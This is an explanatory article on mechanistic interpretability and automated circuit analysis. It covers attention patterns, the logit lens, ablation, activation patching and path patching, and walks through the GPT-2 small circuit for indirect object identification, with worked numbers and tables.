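# Automated circuit analysis: how machines explain what the parts of a neural network do in a task

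## What a circuit is and what it means to explain one

Automated circuit analysis uses software, and lately language models, to work out what the parts of a neural network do during a particular task. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. A network is a large amount of arithmetic, and nobody writes its algorithms by hand. Instead, training adjusts the constants in the arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs are good. Someone who has the weights can compute every intermediate number exactly and still not be able to explain why the network gives one answer rather than another.

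Most of this work concerns language models, and much of it goes back to variations on one unfinished sentence: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent reader continues with "Mary", and so does GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose it partly because a short rule solves it, which is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. Circuit analysis tries to answer questions such as whether the model follows that rule, and which of its parts it uses to do so.

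### From words to a prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector starts a running total at the token's position, and every layer adds to the total. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the *residual stream*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another only through it.

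Each layer has a set of *attention heads*, which run in parallel, and an *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron). Attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position in the text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It computes many weighted sums of the residual stream, passes each sum through a non-linear function, and adds a combination of the results back to the stream. A *neuron* is one of these sums together with its non-linear function. Heads and MLP layers "read" from the stream by multiplying it with a matrix and "write" to it by addition, so whatever an early head writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

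After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called *logits*, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For the sentence about Mary and John, the useful quantity is the *logit difference*, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Exponentiating it gives the ratio of the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 sentences of this type. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

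### Where a head attends and what it copies

An attention head has four weight matrices, and they divide into two pairs with separate jobs. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ give every pair of positions a score:

$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$$

The softmax turns the scores for position $i$ into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, and a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ then determine what the head adds to the stream at position $i$:

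$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Both formulas leave out a scaling constant and a normalization step. The query-key part, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, sets where the head attends. The output-value part, $W_O W_V$, sets what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call the two products the QK circuit and the OV circuit, a narrower use of "circuit" than the one below.

An attention pattern shows which positions a head takes information from, but not what the head does with that information. If a head at the final word "to" puts nearly all its attention on "Mary", its output-value part might raise the logit of "Mary", lower it, or pass on only the fact that a name stood at that position.

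The split between the two parts also affects the model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues trained very small transformers with attention heads and no MLP layers, and looked at how a single head handles phrases that begin with "keep". To help with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", the query-key part has to match "keep" with "in" and with "at", and the output-value part has to make "mind" and "bay" more likely whenever the head attends to "keep". Because the output-value part takes no input from "in" or "at", the same head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. They frequently found errors of this kind, which seem hard to predict without an account of the mechanism.

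### Neurons, features and circuits

The idea of a circuit came from work on image models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied individual neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the weights between them. For example, one neuron that detects cars takes its input from wheel detectors in the lower part of its field of view and window detectors in the upper part. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network whose nodes are features and whose edges are the weights that connect them.

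A *feature* here is a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted combination of its neurons, that responds to some property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The direction may match a single neuron but doesn't have to, since some neurons respond to several different things. One InceptionV1 neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. They make the connections between neurons harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, a single weight stands for 25 relationships. Later researchers have therefore often looked for features by training a sparse dictionary, a second model that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They hope that each direction stands for one concept.

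Elhage and colleagues brought the approach to transformers, whose attention heads had no counterpart in the vision model. Their clearest result was a circuit of two heads that continues a repeated sequence. An example is the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", where for simplicity we treat "Durs" and "ley" as tokens. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it, and records at "ley" that the preceding token was "Durs". A head in the second layer, the *induction head*, has a query at the final "Durs" that matches this record, so it attends to "ley" and copies it into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which fits the account because the second head depends on what the first one wrote. If the account is right, the mechanism should also work on meaningless text. When they ran the model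 on random tokens repeated three times, the heads attended to the positions the theory predicted.

That success covers only part of the model. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and in 2021 the same researchers reported much less progress in understanding them.

The usual definition for language models is now coarser than the original one. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as the subgraph of the model's computation responsible for some behaviour, with whole components such as attention heads as its nodes. The analyst chooses how finely to divide the model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, list some of the options: heads and MLP layers, separate nodes for queries, keys and values, individual neurons, or a node for each token position. Speaking of *the* circuit for a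 task also assumes that there is only one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls this assumption the functional anisotropy hypothesis and argues that much of the literature has built it into its definitions and benchmarks without stating it.

### Finding the components and explaining them

Circuit analysis has to establish which components matter for the task, what each contributes, and how their contributions combine into an algorithm. Finding the components that matter is called *localization*, and the answers to the other two questions make up a *circuit explanation*.

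Localization rests mainly on interventions such as activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on a different input and measures how much the answer changes. Suppose patching either of two heads cuts the logit difference by the same amount. One head might write "Mary" into the prediction, while the other might write something at an earlier layer that changes where the first one attends. A description of the algorithm would have to include both roles, but the size of the effect doesn't distinguish them.

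A very small case shows how much is still missing once the components are in hand. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, use a two-layer transformer that gives, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter "x". For the input a, x, b, x the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Localization picks out the first MLP layer and one attention head in the second layer. Plenty of programs would fit that finding. The explanation is that the MLP layer marks each "x" with a one and everything else with a zero, and that the head spreads its attention evenly over the positions so far:

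$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, m_j = \frac{1}{i}\sum_{j \le i} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the mark at position $j$, and the fraction is the average of the marks. With the roles stated this way, we can predict what an intervention will do. For example, replacing the MLP layer's output at "b" with its output at an "x" should raise the last two fractions from 1/3 and 1/2 to 2/3 and 3/4.

Khan and colleagues turn this into a formal task. The explainer receives examples of the model's inputs and outputs and a located circuit $\{c_1, \ldots, c_n\}$. It must return a role label and a note in plain words for each component, and a description of what the model computes through the circuit as a whole.

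### What counts as a functional role

"This head is important for names" is too vague to be a functional role, because almost any experimental result would be consistent with it. Two more precise candidates for a head in the Mary and John sentence are that it attends to the name that occurs only once and raises that name's logit, or that it attends to the first name in the sentence and raises that name's logit. In the original sentence, the head would raise the logit of "Mary" under either candidate. If the opening is changed to "When John and Mary went", it would still raise "Mary" under the first candidate but would raise "John" under the second, so a single experiment can rule out at least one of them.

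*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets out criteria for explanations in this field. An explanation should concern the network itself, not the software around it. It should refer to things that really exist inside the model, trace a chain of causes from input to output, and be falsifiable. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they explain that being falsifiable means yielding testable predictions.

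The causal requirement rules out much evidence that looks persuasive. A probe is a small classifier that learns to read a concept off a model's activations. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output. Looking only at the inputs that activate a component most strongly is risky for a similar reason. They cite an experiment on BERT, an earlier language model, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction in its activations depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a stricter standard from the philosopher Harding. Activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, removing that information makes the model perform worse, and inserting it where it does not belong can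 make the model err accordingly.

A component's role also depends on the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists some known types of head that implement different algorithms depending on context, while *S^3martCirc* (2026) cites evidence that components keep consistent roles when several tasks reuse them. Both can be true, since they can apply to different components. Experiments on sentences about giving drinks support a claim about what a head does in such sentences, but a general name for the head needs evidence from other text.

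Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only at a chosen level of precision, under a chosen measure of precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder account than someone who wants guarantees about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also borrow the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. A neural network's implementation is already fully known, since it is matrix multiplication. Circuit explanations are meant to describe the algorithm. Matching outputs is not enough for this, because two procedures can give all the same answers through different steps. They therefore separate behavioural faithfulness, where the outputs agree, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps agree as well. Most circuit research uses "faithfulness" in the weaker,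 behavioural sense.

### Why researchers want to automate the work

Doing all this by hand is slow. An analyst inspects activations, guesses at a role, designs an intervention, revises the guess and starts again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that the analyst's own judgment decides what gets tested, and that the procedure becomes impractical even for a model of moderate size, which has thousands of connections. Conmy and colleagues put the number of edges at 32,000 in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, while GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) write in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* that circuit analyses have typically taken several researchers and a lot of time, and that human expertise has become the bottleneck.

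Localization is the most automated stage so far. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for the edges of a circuit but left the interpretation of its nodes to people. Three years later, Khan and colleagues still described the explanation stage as largely manual. Haklay and colleagues set out to automate that stage with a system that takes a task, a set of prompts and a list of components already known to take part, and produces descriptions of the components' roles. However, Sharkey and colleagues judged in 2025 that fully automating the existing pipelines would not give satisfactory explanations, because the methods for dividing a network into components and for checking the resulting circuits were still faulty.

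## The experiments that show what a component does

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent three main experiments, which human analysts also use. It can look up a head's attention pattern, translate a hidden state into words, or replace a component's output and see how the answer changes. Replacing an output gives much better evidence that the answer depends on the component, because it is an intervention, while the other two only observe a normal run of the model.

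### Attention patterns

To obtain an attention pattern, the analyst only has to run the model on a sentence and record the weights $A_{ij}$. A high weight on an informative word such as "Mary" suggests what the head might be for.

Very often, a head attends mainly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in inputs of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half its attention to the first one in every layer except the bottom two. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B, a large open model from Meta, went to the first token in a typical prompt.

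Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something, but attending to a sink lets it add almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In their example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds very little unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

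An attention weight is a poor measure of how much information moves, because a large weight on a short vector can contribute less than a small weight on a long one. Haklay and colleagues deal with the sink by dropping the first token and rescaling the other weights. This makes patterns easier to read, but if a head gives 98% of its attention to the first token, rescaling inflates the remaining 2% until it looks like a full pattern.

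A head's attention pattern also varies from text to text. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 passages of general text, it gave the previous token the highest weight in only 42% of them.

### The logit lens

The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's final step early. Write $h_t^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$. The lens computes

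$$p_t^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_t^{(l)})\right)$$

LN is the final layer norm, a rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns a vector into logits. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Running the lens at every layer shows at which layer "Mary" overtakes "John".

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers of the network represent words in the same directions as the final layer. This assumption often fails, especially in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) puts the lens's systematic error at around 4 to 5 bits for most layers and shows that the statistics of hidden states drift from layer to layer. It proposes the tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) finds that the logit lens's top predictions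 at early layers come mostly from outside the thousand most frequent tokens, probably because nearly the whole vocabulary lies outside them.

A model may be able to use an answer that the lens doesn't find. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, extracted directions that, when added to the residual stream, make a model perform a simple task such as giving antonyms. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, this steering worked even though the right answer was almost never among the lens's top ten guesses at any layer. A more flexible trained decoder recovered the answer in five of those ten cases, but none of the decoders Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. The lens seems most useful late in a computation, when the answer is already represented as a word.

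### Dividing the logit difference among components

The residual stream is a sum, so we can divide the logit difference among the components that added to it. Let $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ be the rows of $W_U$ for the two names, $h_c$ the output of component $c$ at the last position, and $\sigma$ the scale that the final layer norm divides by. Leaving out constant terms,

$$\text{logit difference} \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_c (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})\cdot h_c$$

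Each term is the *direct logit attribution* of one component. The terms aren't fully independent, because $\sigma$ depends on all the components. Wang and colleagues left the scaling out of their measurements, since the corrections they tried were complicated and gave similar results.

Direct attribution doesn't measure the effects a component has through other components. An early head that only changes where a later head attends gets a score near zero, and its effect is counted in the later head's score.

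The logit difference is also the usual measure for interventions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to the alternatives for two reasons. First, a component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't change the difference, which is what we want if the question is how the model chooses between them. Second, contributions to logits add up, whereas their effect on probabilities depends on the starting point, so adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

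Measuring effects by probability can also miss heads that work against the right answer. In the altered prompts that Zhang and Nanda (2023) used in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, the right name had a probability of only 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most that much. Their search by probability missed one such head that a search by logit difference found.

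### Ablation

*Ablation* is the simplest way to find out what the model would have done if a component had behaved differently, which we cannot learn from observation. The analyst removes the component's contribution and measures how far performance drops. The analyst has to replace the contribution with something, and the choice affects the result.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way and switched to mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This removes only the information that varies across those prompts. Averaging over sentences like the one about Mary and John would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, since that is true of all of them, so they used sentences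 with three different names instead. They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammatical information.

Resample ablation replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. The replacement is therefore a value the component actually produces, which zero or an average may not be.

If ablating a component's output lowers performance, the model relied on something in that output for the tested prompts, but the ablation does not identify what. If performance stays the same, the component may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

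### Activation patching, with numbers

*Activation patching* narrows the question by choosing the replacement deliberately. It needs a clean prompt and a counterfactual prompt that differs in one respect. Take the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt. For the counterfactual, let Mary do the giving: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". The procedure has three runs:

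1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the outputs of its components.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the logits.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the saved one. Later layers recompute as usual.

The logit difference is always "Mary" minus "John". All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Logit difference |
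|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Counterfactual | 12.0 | 14.0 | −2.0 |
| Counterfactual, with head A's clean output | 13.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual, with head B's clean output | 12.0 | 11.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean, with head A's counterfactual output | 14.5 | 12.5 | 2.0 |

Zhang and Nanda divide the change that a patch causes by the whole gap between the two prompts. For head A this gives

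$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{counterfactual}}{\text{clean} - \text{counterfactual}} = \frac{0.5-(-2.0)}{3.0-(-2.0)} = 0.5$$

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Patching head A restores half the gap. An analyst would normally repeat this for every head or, in a larger model, use a faster approximation based on gradients.

Head B also scores 0.5, but its patch lowers the logit for "John" without changing the one for "Mary". The head may carry a real signal against "John", or the patch may have damaged the run. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that, because the counterfactual run favours "John", indiscriminate damage can lower that logit and look like a success. They recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately.

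The last row of the table shows the reverse experiment. Putting head A's counterfactual output into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 3.0 to 2.0, only a fifth of the gap. Heimersheim and Nanda call patching to restore the behaviour denoising, and patching to break it noising. Denoising tests whether an output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to keep it.

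Restoring a head can have a larger or smaller effect than breaking it, depending on what the rest of the model does. If the answer requires both of two heads, restoring one does nothing while the other is still wrong, but breaking either one ruins the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one works and breaking one does no harm. Real heads fall somewhere in between, and head A's numbers suggest that some other part of the model supplies much of the same information.

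A denoising patch can succeed even if the patched component did only part of the computation. The component's saved output comes from a run in which every earlier component also received the clean prompt, so that output includes their contributions.

### How the counterfactual prompt sets the question

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. The model also has to recognize that the text is English and that a name should come next, but both are true of either prompt, so patching misses those parts of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda list several counterfactuals for this task, which the table below adapts and extends.

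| Names in the opening | Who gives the drink | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | John | Mary | (clean prompt) |
| Mary and John | Mary | John | The right name and its place in the opening |
| John and Mary | Mary | John | The right name only |
| John and Mary | John | Mary | The place of the right name only |
| Mary and John | Alice | Neither | Whether a name occurs twice |
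| Alice and Bob | Charlie | Neither | All the names, and whether one occurs twice |

A head might pass on only the position of the right name. Patching would show an effect if Mary became the giver and the opening stayed the same. If the opening names were also swapped, the right name would come first in both prompts, so the head's output would be the same and patching would show no effect. Swapping the opening names while keeping John as the giver would isolate the position, but the right answer would then be "Mary" in both prompts, and the formula for the normalized effect would divide by something close to zero. The analyst would need to measure something inside the model instead, such as how much a later head attends to "Mary".

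These choices affect which components a search finds. Zhang and Nanda searched GPT-2 small for three heads that, according to Wang and colleagues, copy the right name into the prediction. When they changed the giver to the other name and measured the logit difference, the search found one of the three. When they replaced the two opening names with random ones, nearly every version of the search found all three. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly uses two sets of counterfactuals for multiple-choice questions, one that changes the letter of the right answer and one that changes its content.

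Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to the token embeddings, so that they don't have to write a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that this can break the mechanism under study. On normal prompts, the three name-copying heads gave an average of 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise on the second mention of the subject, the heads gave 0.26 to the right name and 0.21 to the other. When that mention was replaced with the other name instead, the heads worked as usual, with the two names' roles exchanged.

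### Path patching

Replacing a head's output affects every later component that uses it. Suppose head A matters and a later head B takes input from it. A may influence the answer only through B, or it may influence the answer directly while B boosts or dampens the result. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that ordinary patching cannot distinguish these arrangements. *Path patching* separates them by sending the replaced output to one chosen target and leaving the original in place for everything else.

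Wang and colleagues introduced the method for connections between attention heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths through a network. Their small example has two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running total. The input reaches the output along four paths, and they give each path its own copy of the input:

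$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

If all four copies are equal, this is the original network. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, we set $x_3$ to the counterfactual input and keep the original input in the other three copies. Ordinary patching of $f_0$ would also change $x_1$, mixing the effects of the two routes.

They used this to test the standard two-head account of how induction heads continue a repeated sequence. In a two-layer model, they kept only the paths this account needs and fed unrelated text into the others. A score of 100% would mean the model's loss stayed the same on every example, and 0% would mean the account did no better than assuming the induction heads play no part. The account scored 28.2%.

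Adding further paths raised the score to 73.5%. The heads also used information from other first-layer heads and matched stretches of up to three tokens. One of the heads seemed to copy earlier words that tend to recur, whether or not a sequence was repeating. Everything in the simple account may be true, but it was far from complete, and the attention patterns that suggested it did not show how much was missing.

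According to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, the score measures whether an account is sufficient, not whether it is complete. If a model decided by majority vote among identical components, an account that named only a bare majority of them would score perfectly. The score also applies only to the kind of text the researchers tested.

### When interventions mislead

Suppose patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. A circuit explanation usually assumes that the head would still contribute 0.5 if an earlier head changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this. Summarize the earlier head's output by a number $a$ and the later head's by $b$, with $a_0$ as the normal value of $a$. If we patch the earlier head, the later one recomputes, and in the simplest case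 it lands on a line $b = ma + c$. If we patch the later head, $a$ stays at $a_0$. Now take any formula that predicts the logit difference from $a$ and $b$, and add a multiple of

$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

This term is zero in both experiments, so the two formulas fit all the data equally well. They disagree once both heads change together.

Patching both heads solves this problem. The analyst changes the earlier head, then compares the answer when the later head's output is replaced and when it is held at its normal value. Kadu and colleagues tried this on one connection in GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary and John task. In the median run, the later head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. The usual assumption worked well in this case, though they consider the result exploratory.

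A patch can also put the model into a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the origin. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore how it differs from natural ones. It is worrying if it activates a pathway the model never normally uses and still produces the answer the analyst expected.

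In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models and made sure they stayed inactive on every test prompt. Common measures of how far a patched state is from natural states did not reliably show which successful interventions depended on the planted pathways. Methods that search for the most effective intervention were especially likely to use them. On a pronoun task, when the pathways were visible in individual neurons, they dominated 81 to 100% of one such method's successes.

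It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, which is reassuring for simple patching in these smaller models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one search method's successes on subject–verb agreement were candidates for this problem after Liu and Chen barred the method from the directions that carry the main signal. However, the check has trouble detecting pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

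### From a role to a prediction

An intervention can decide between candidate roles for a component only if each role would lead to a different result. Khan and colleagues built an agent that writes down its prediction before it runs a test, along with the activations it will change and the result that would support or refute its hypothesis. An analyst can test a whole proposed algorithm in the same way, by changing one of its variables and predicting the new answer.

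Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with different numbers before the hyphen. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Two heads in the middle layers looked more important when the researchers corrupted the number with noise than when they swapped it for a different number. They guessed that these heads help the model recognize that the token before the hyphen is a number at all.

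If so, replacing either head's output with its output from a noisy run should make a numerical continuation less likely, while using its output from a run with a different number should make no difference. With the noisy outputs, the probability of a numerical continuation fell to 82.5% for one head and 83.9% for the other. With the outputs from a different number, it was 88.0% and 88.3%. If the heads mainly passed on the number's value, using outputs from a different number should also have changed which continuations were likely, but the distribution hardly changed. All of these prompts share one sentence frame, so it is still unknown whether the heads recognize numbers in other contexts.

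## A circuit explained by hand: choosing the right name in GPT-2

Wang and colleagues combined these experiments to explain how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, sorted into seven classes. The circuit is still a common test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses the same task and model partly because its findings can be compared with the known circuit.

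According to Wang and colleagues, the heads together carry out a short algorithm:

1. Find the names that have appeared so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. In each round, they used path patching to find heads that directly affect the part of the circuit they already knew. Then they looked at where the new heads attend and designed further tests of what those heads do. The sentences came from 15 templates filled with common first names. The replacement outputs came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so patching a head that helps with the task should lower the logit difference.

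Researchers usually name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero. Head 9.6, for example, is in the tenth layer.

### The heads that write the name

The researchers first searched for heads that directly affect the logits at the final "to". Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

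The three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average of 59% of their attention. To find out what they do with the name, Wang and colleagues compared each head's attention to a name with how much its output raised that name's logit. Across 500 sentences, the correlation was above 0.81.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the heads copy names in general. They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by each head's output-value matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. For all three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these heads *name movers*.

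Heads 10.7 and 11.10, called *negative name movers*, also attend to names but lower the logits of those names, which makes the right answer less likely. With the sign of the output-value matrix reversed, they scored 98% on the copying test, against 12% for an average head. They may make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training loss when it is wrong, but this is speculation.

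### Why the name movers attend to Mary

A name mover would copy "John" just as well if it attended to "John", so we have to explain why it attends to "Mary". Its attention depends on its query at the final "to" and the keys at the earlier words. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the key at "Mary" probably holds little information about the task, because the name comes early in the sentence. So they looked for heads that affect the query and found four: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

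Patching the paths from all four heads into the name movers' queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads normally keep attention away from the subject (S), so they are called *S-inhibition heads*.

S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". They could pass on the name itself, so that the name movers attend less to the word "John", or the position of its first mention, so that the name movers attend less to that position whatever word is there. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues replaced only the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. The table shows the patterns with example names. The logit difference is always "Mary" minus "John", as in the original sentence.

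| Sentence supplying the four heads' outputs | Repeated name | Position of its first mention | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John… John gave | Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob… Bob gave | Unrelated | Original | 2.45 |
| John and Mary… Mary gave | Swapped | Original | 1.77 |
| John and Mary… John gave | Original | Swapped | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice… Bob gave | Unrelated | Swapped | −1.96 |
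| Mary and John… Mary gave | Swapped | Swapped | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the swapped one, while $t$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the swapped name. Position has more than twice the effect of the name. In the fourth row, the right answer to both sentences is "Mary", but the patched model prefers "John" because the position signal steers the name movers away from "Mary".

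The position seems to be relative. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with extra text in front, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57 instead of 3.56).

### Where the position signal comes from

Since the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", some earlier head must have written the position of the first "John" there. Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values identified four such heads, which form two pairs based on their attention patterns.

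Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues called them *duplicate-token heads*. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend to "went", the word after the first "John", as an induction head would. Patching the paths into the keys at "went" revealed the earlier heads that the induction mechanism needs. These are heads 2.2 and 4.11, called *previous-token heads*.

If these labels are right, the heads should behave the same way in text without names or grammar. Wang and colleagues tested this on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three that attended most to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for attending to the token after that copy. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended most to the previous token.

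Another patching experiment linked the duplicate-token and induction heads to the position signal. Replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When the replacement outputs came from sentences with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large.

An induction head would usually copy "went", which doesn't help here. In this circuit, later heads use its output as a sign that "John" has appeared before, and where. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output carries this information.

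They also found three heads that act on the S-inhibition heads' keys. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 resemble induction heads and 0.10 resembles a duplicate-token head, but their attention is less focused, so the paper calls them "fuzzy". Head 5.8 gives "went" less than 0.1 of its attention. Head 0.10 did not stand out on random tokens, but in ordinary web text it attends to the earlier mention of a repeated name.

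### Heads that take over after an ablation

In most classes, several heads do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. When they ablated all three known name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Someone relying on ablation alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

When Wang and colleagues repeated the search in the ablated model, they found other heads writing the name. They classified eight of these as *backup name movers*. Before the ablation, four of them had behaved much like name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had attended mainly to "John". Head 10.7, a negative name mover, switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. They suggest that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test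 this.

The full circuit is as follows.

| Class | Heads | Main role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Supply the same information by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
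| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" into the prediction |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help write the name when the name movers are missing |

The table has no MLP layers because Wang and colleagues left them intact throughout the main analysis. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the model's preference. Ablating any other single MLP layer did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later layers evidently do something for the task that the explanation leaves out.

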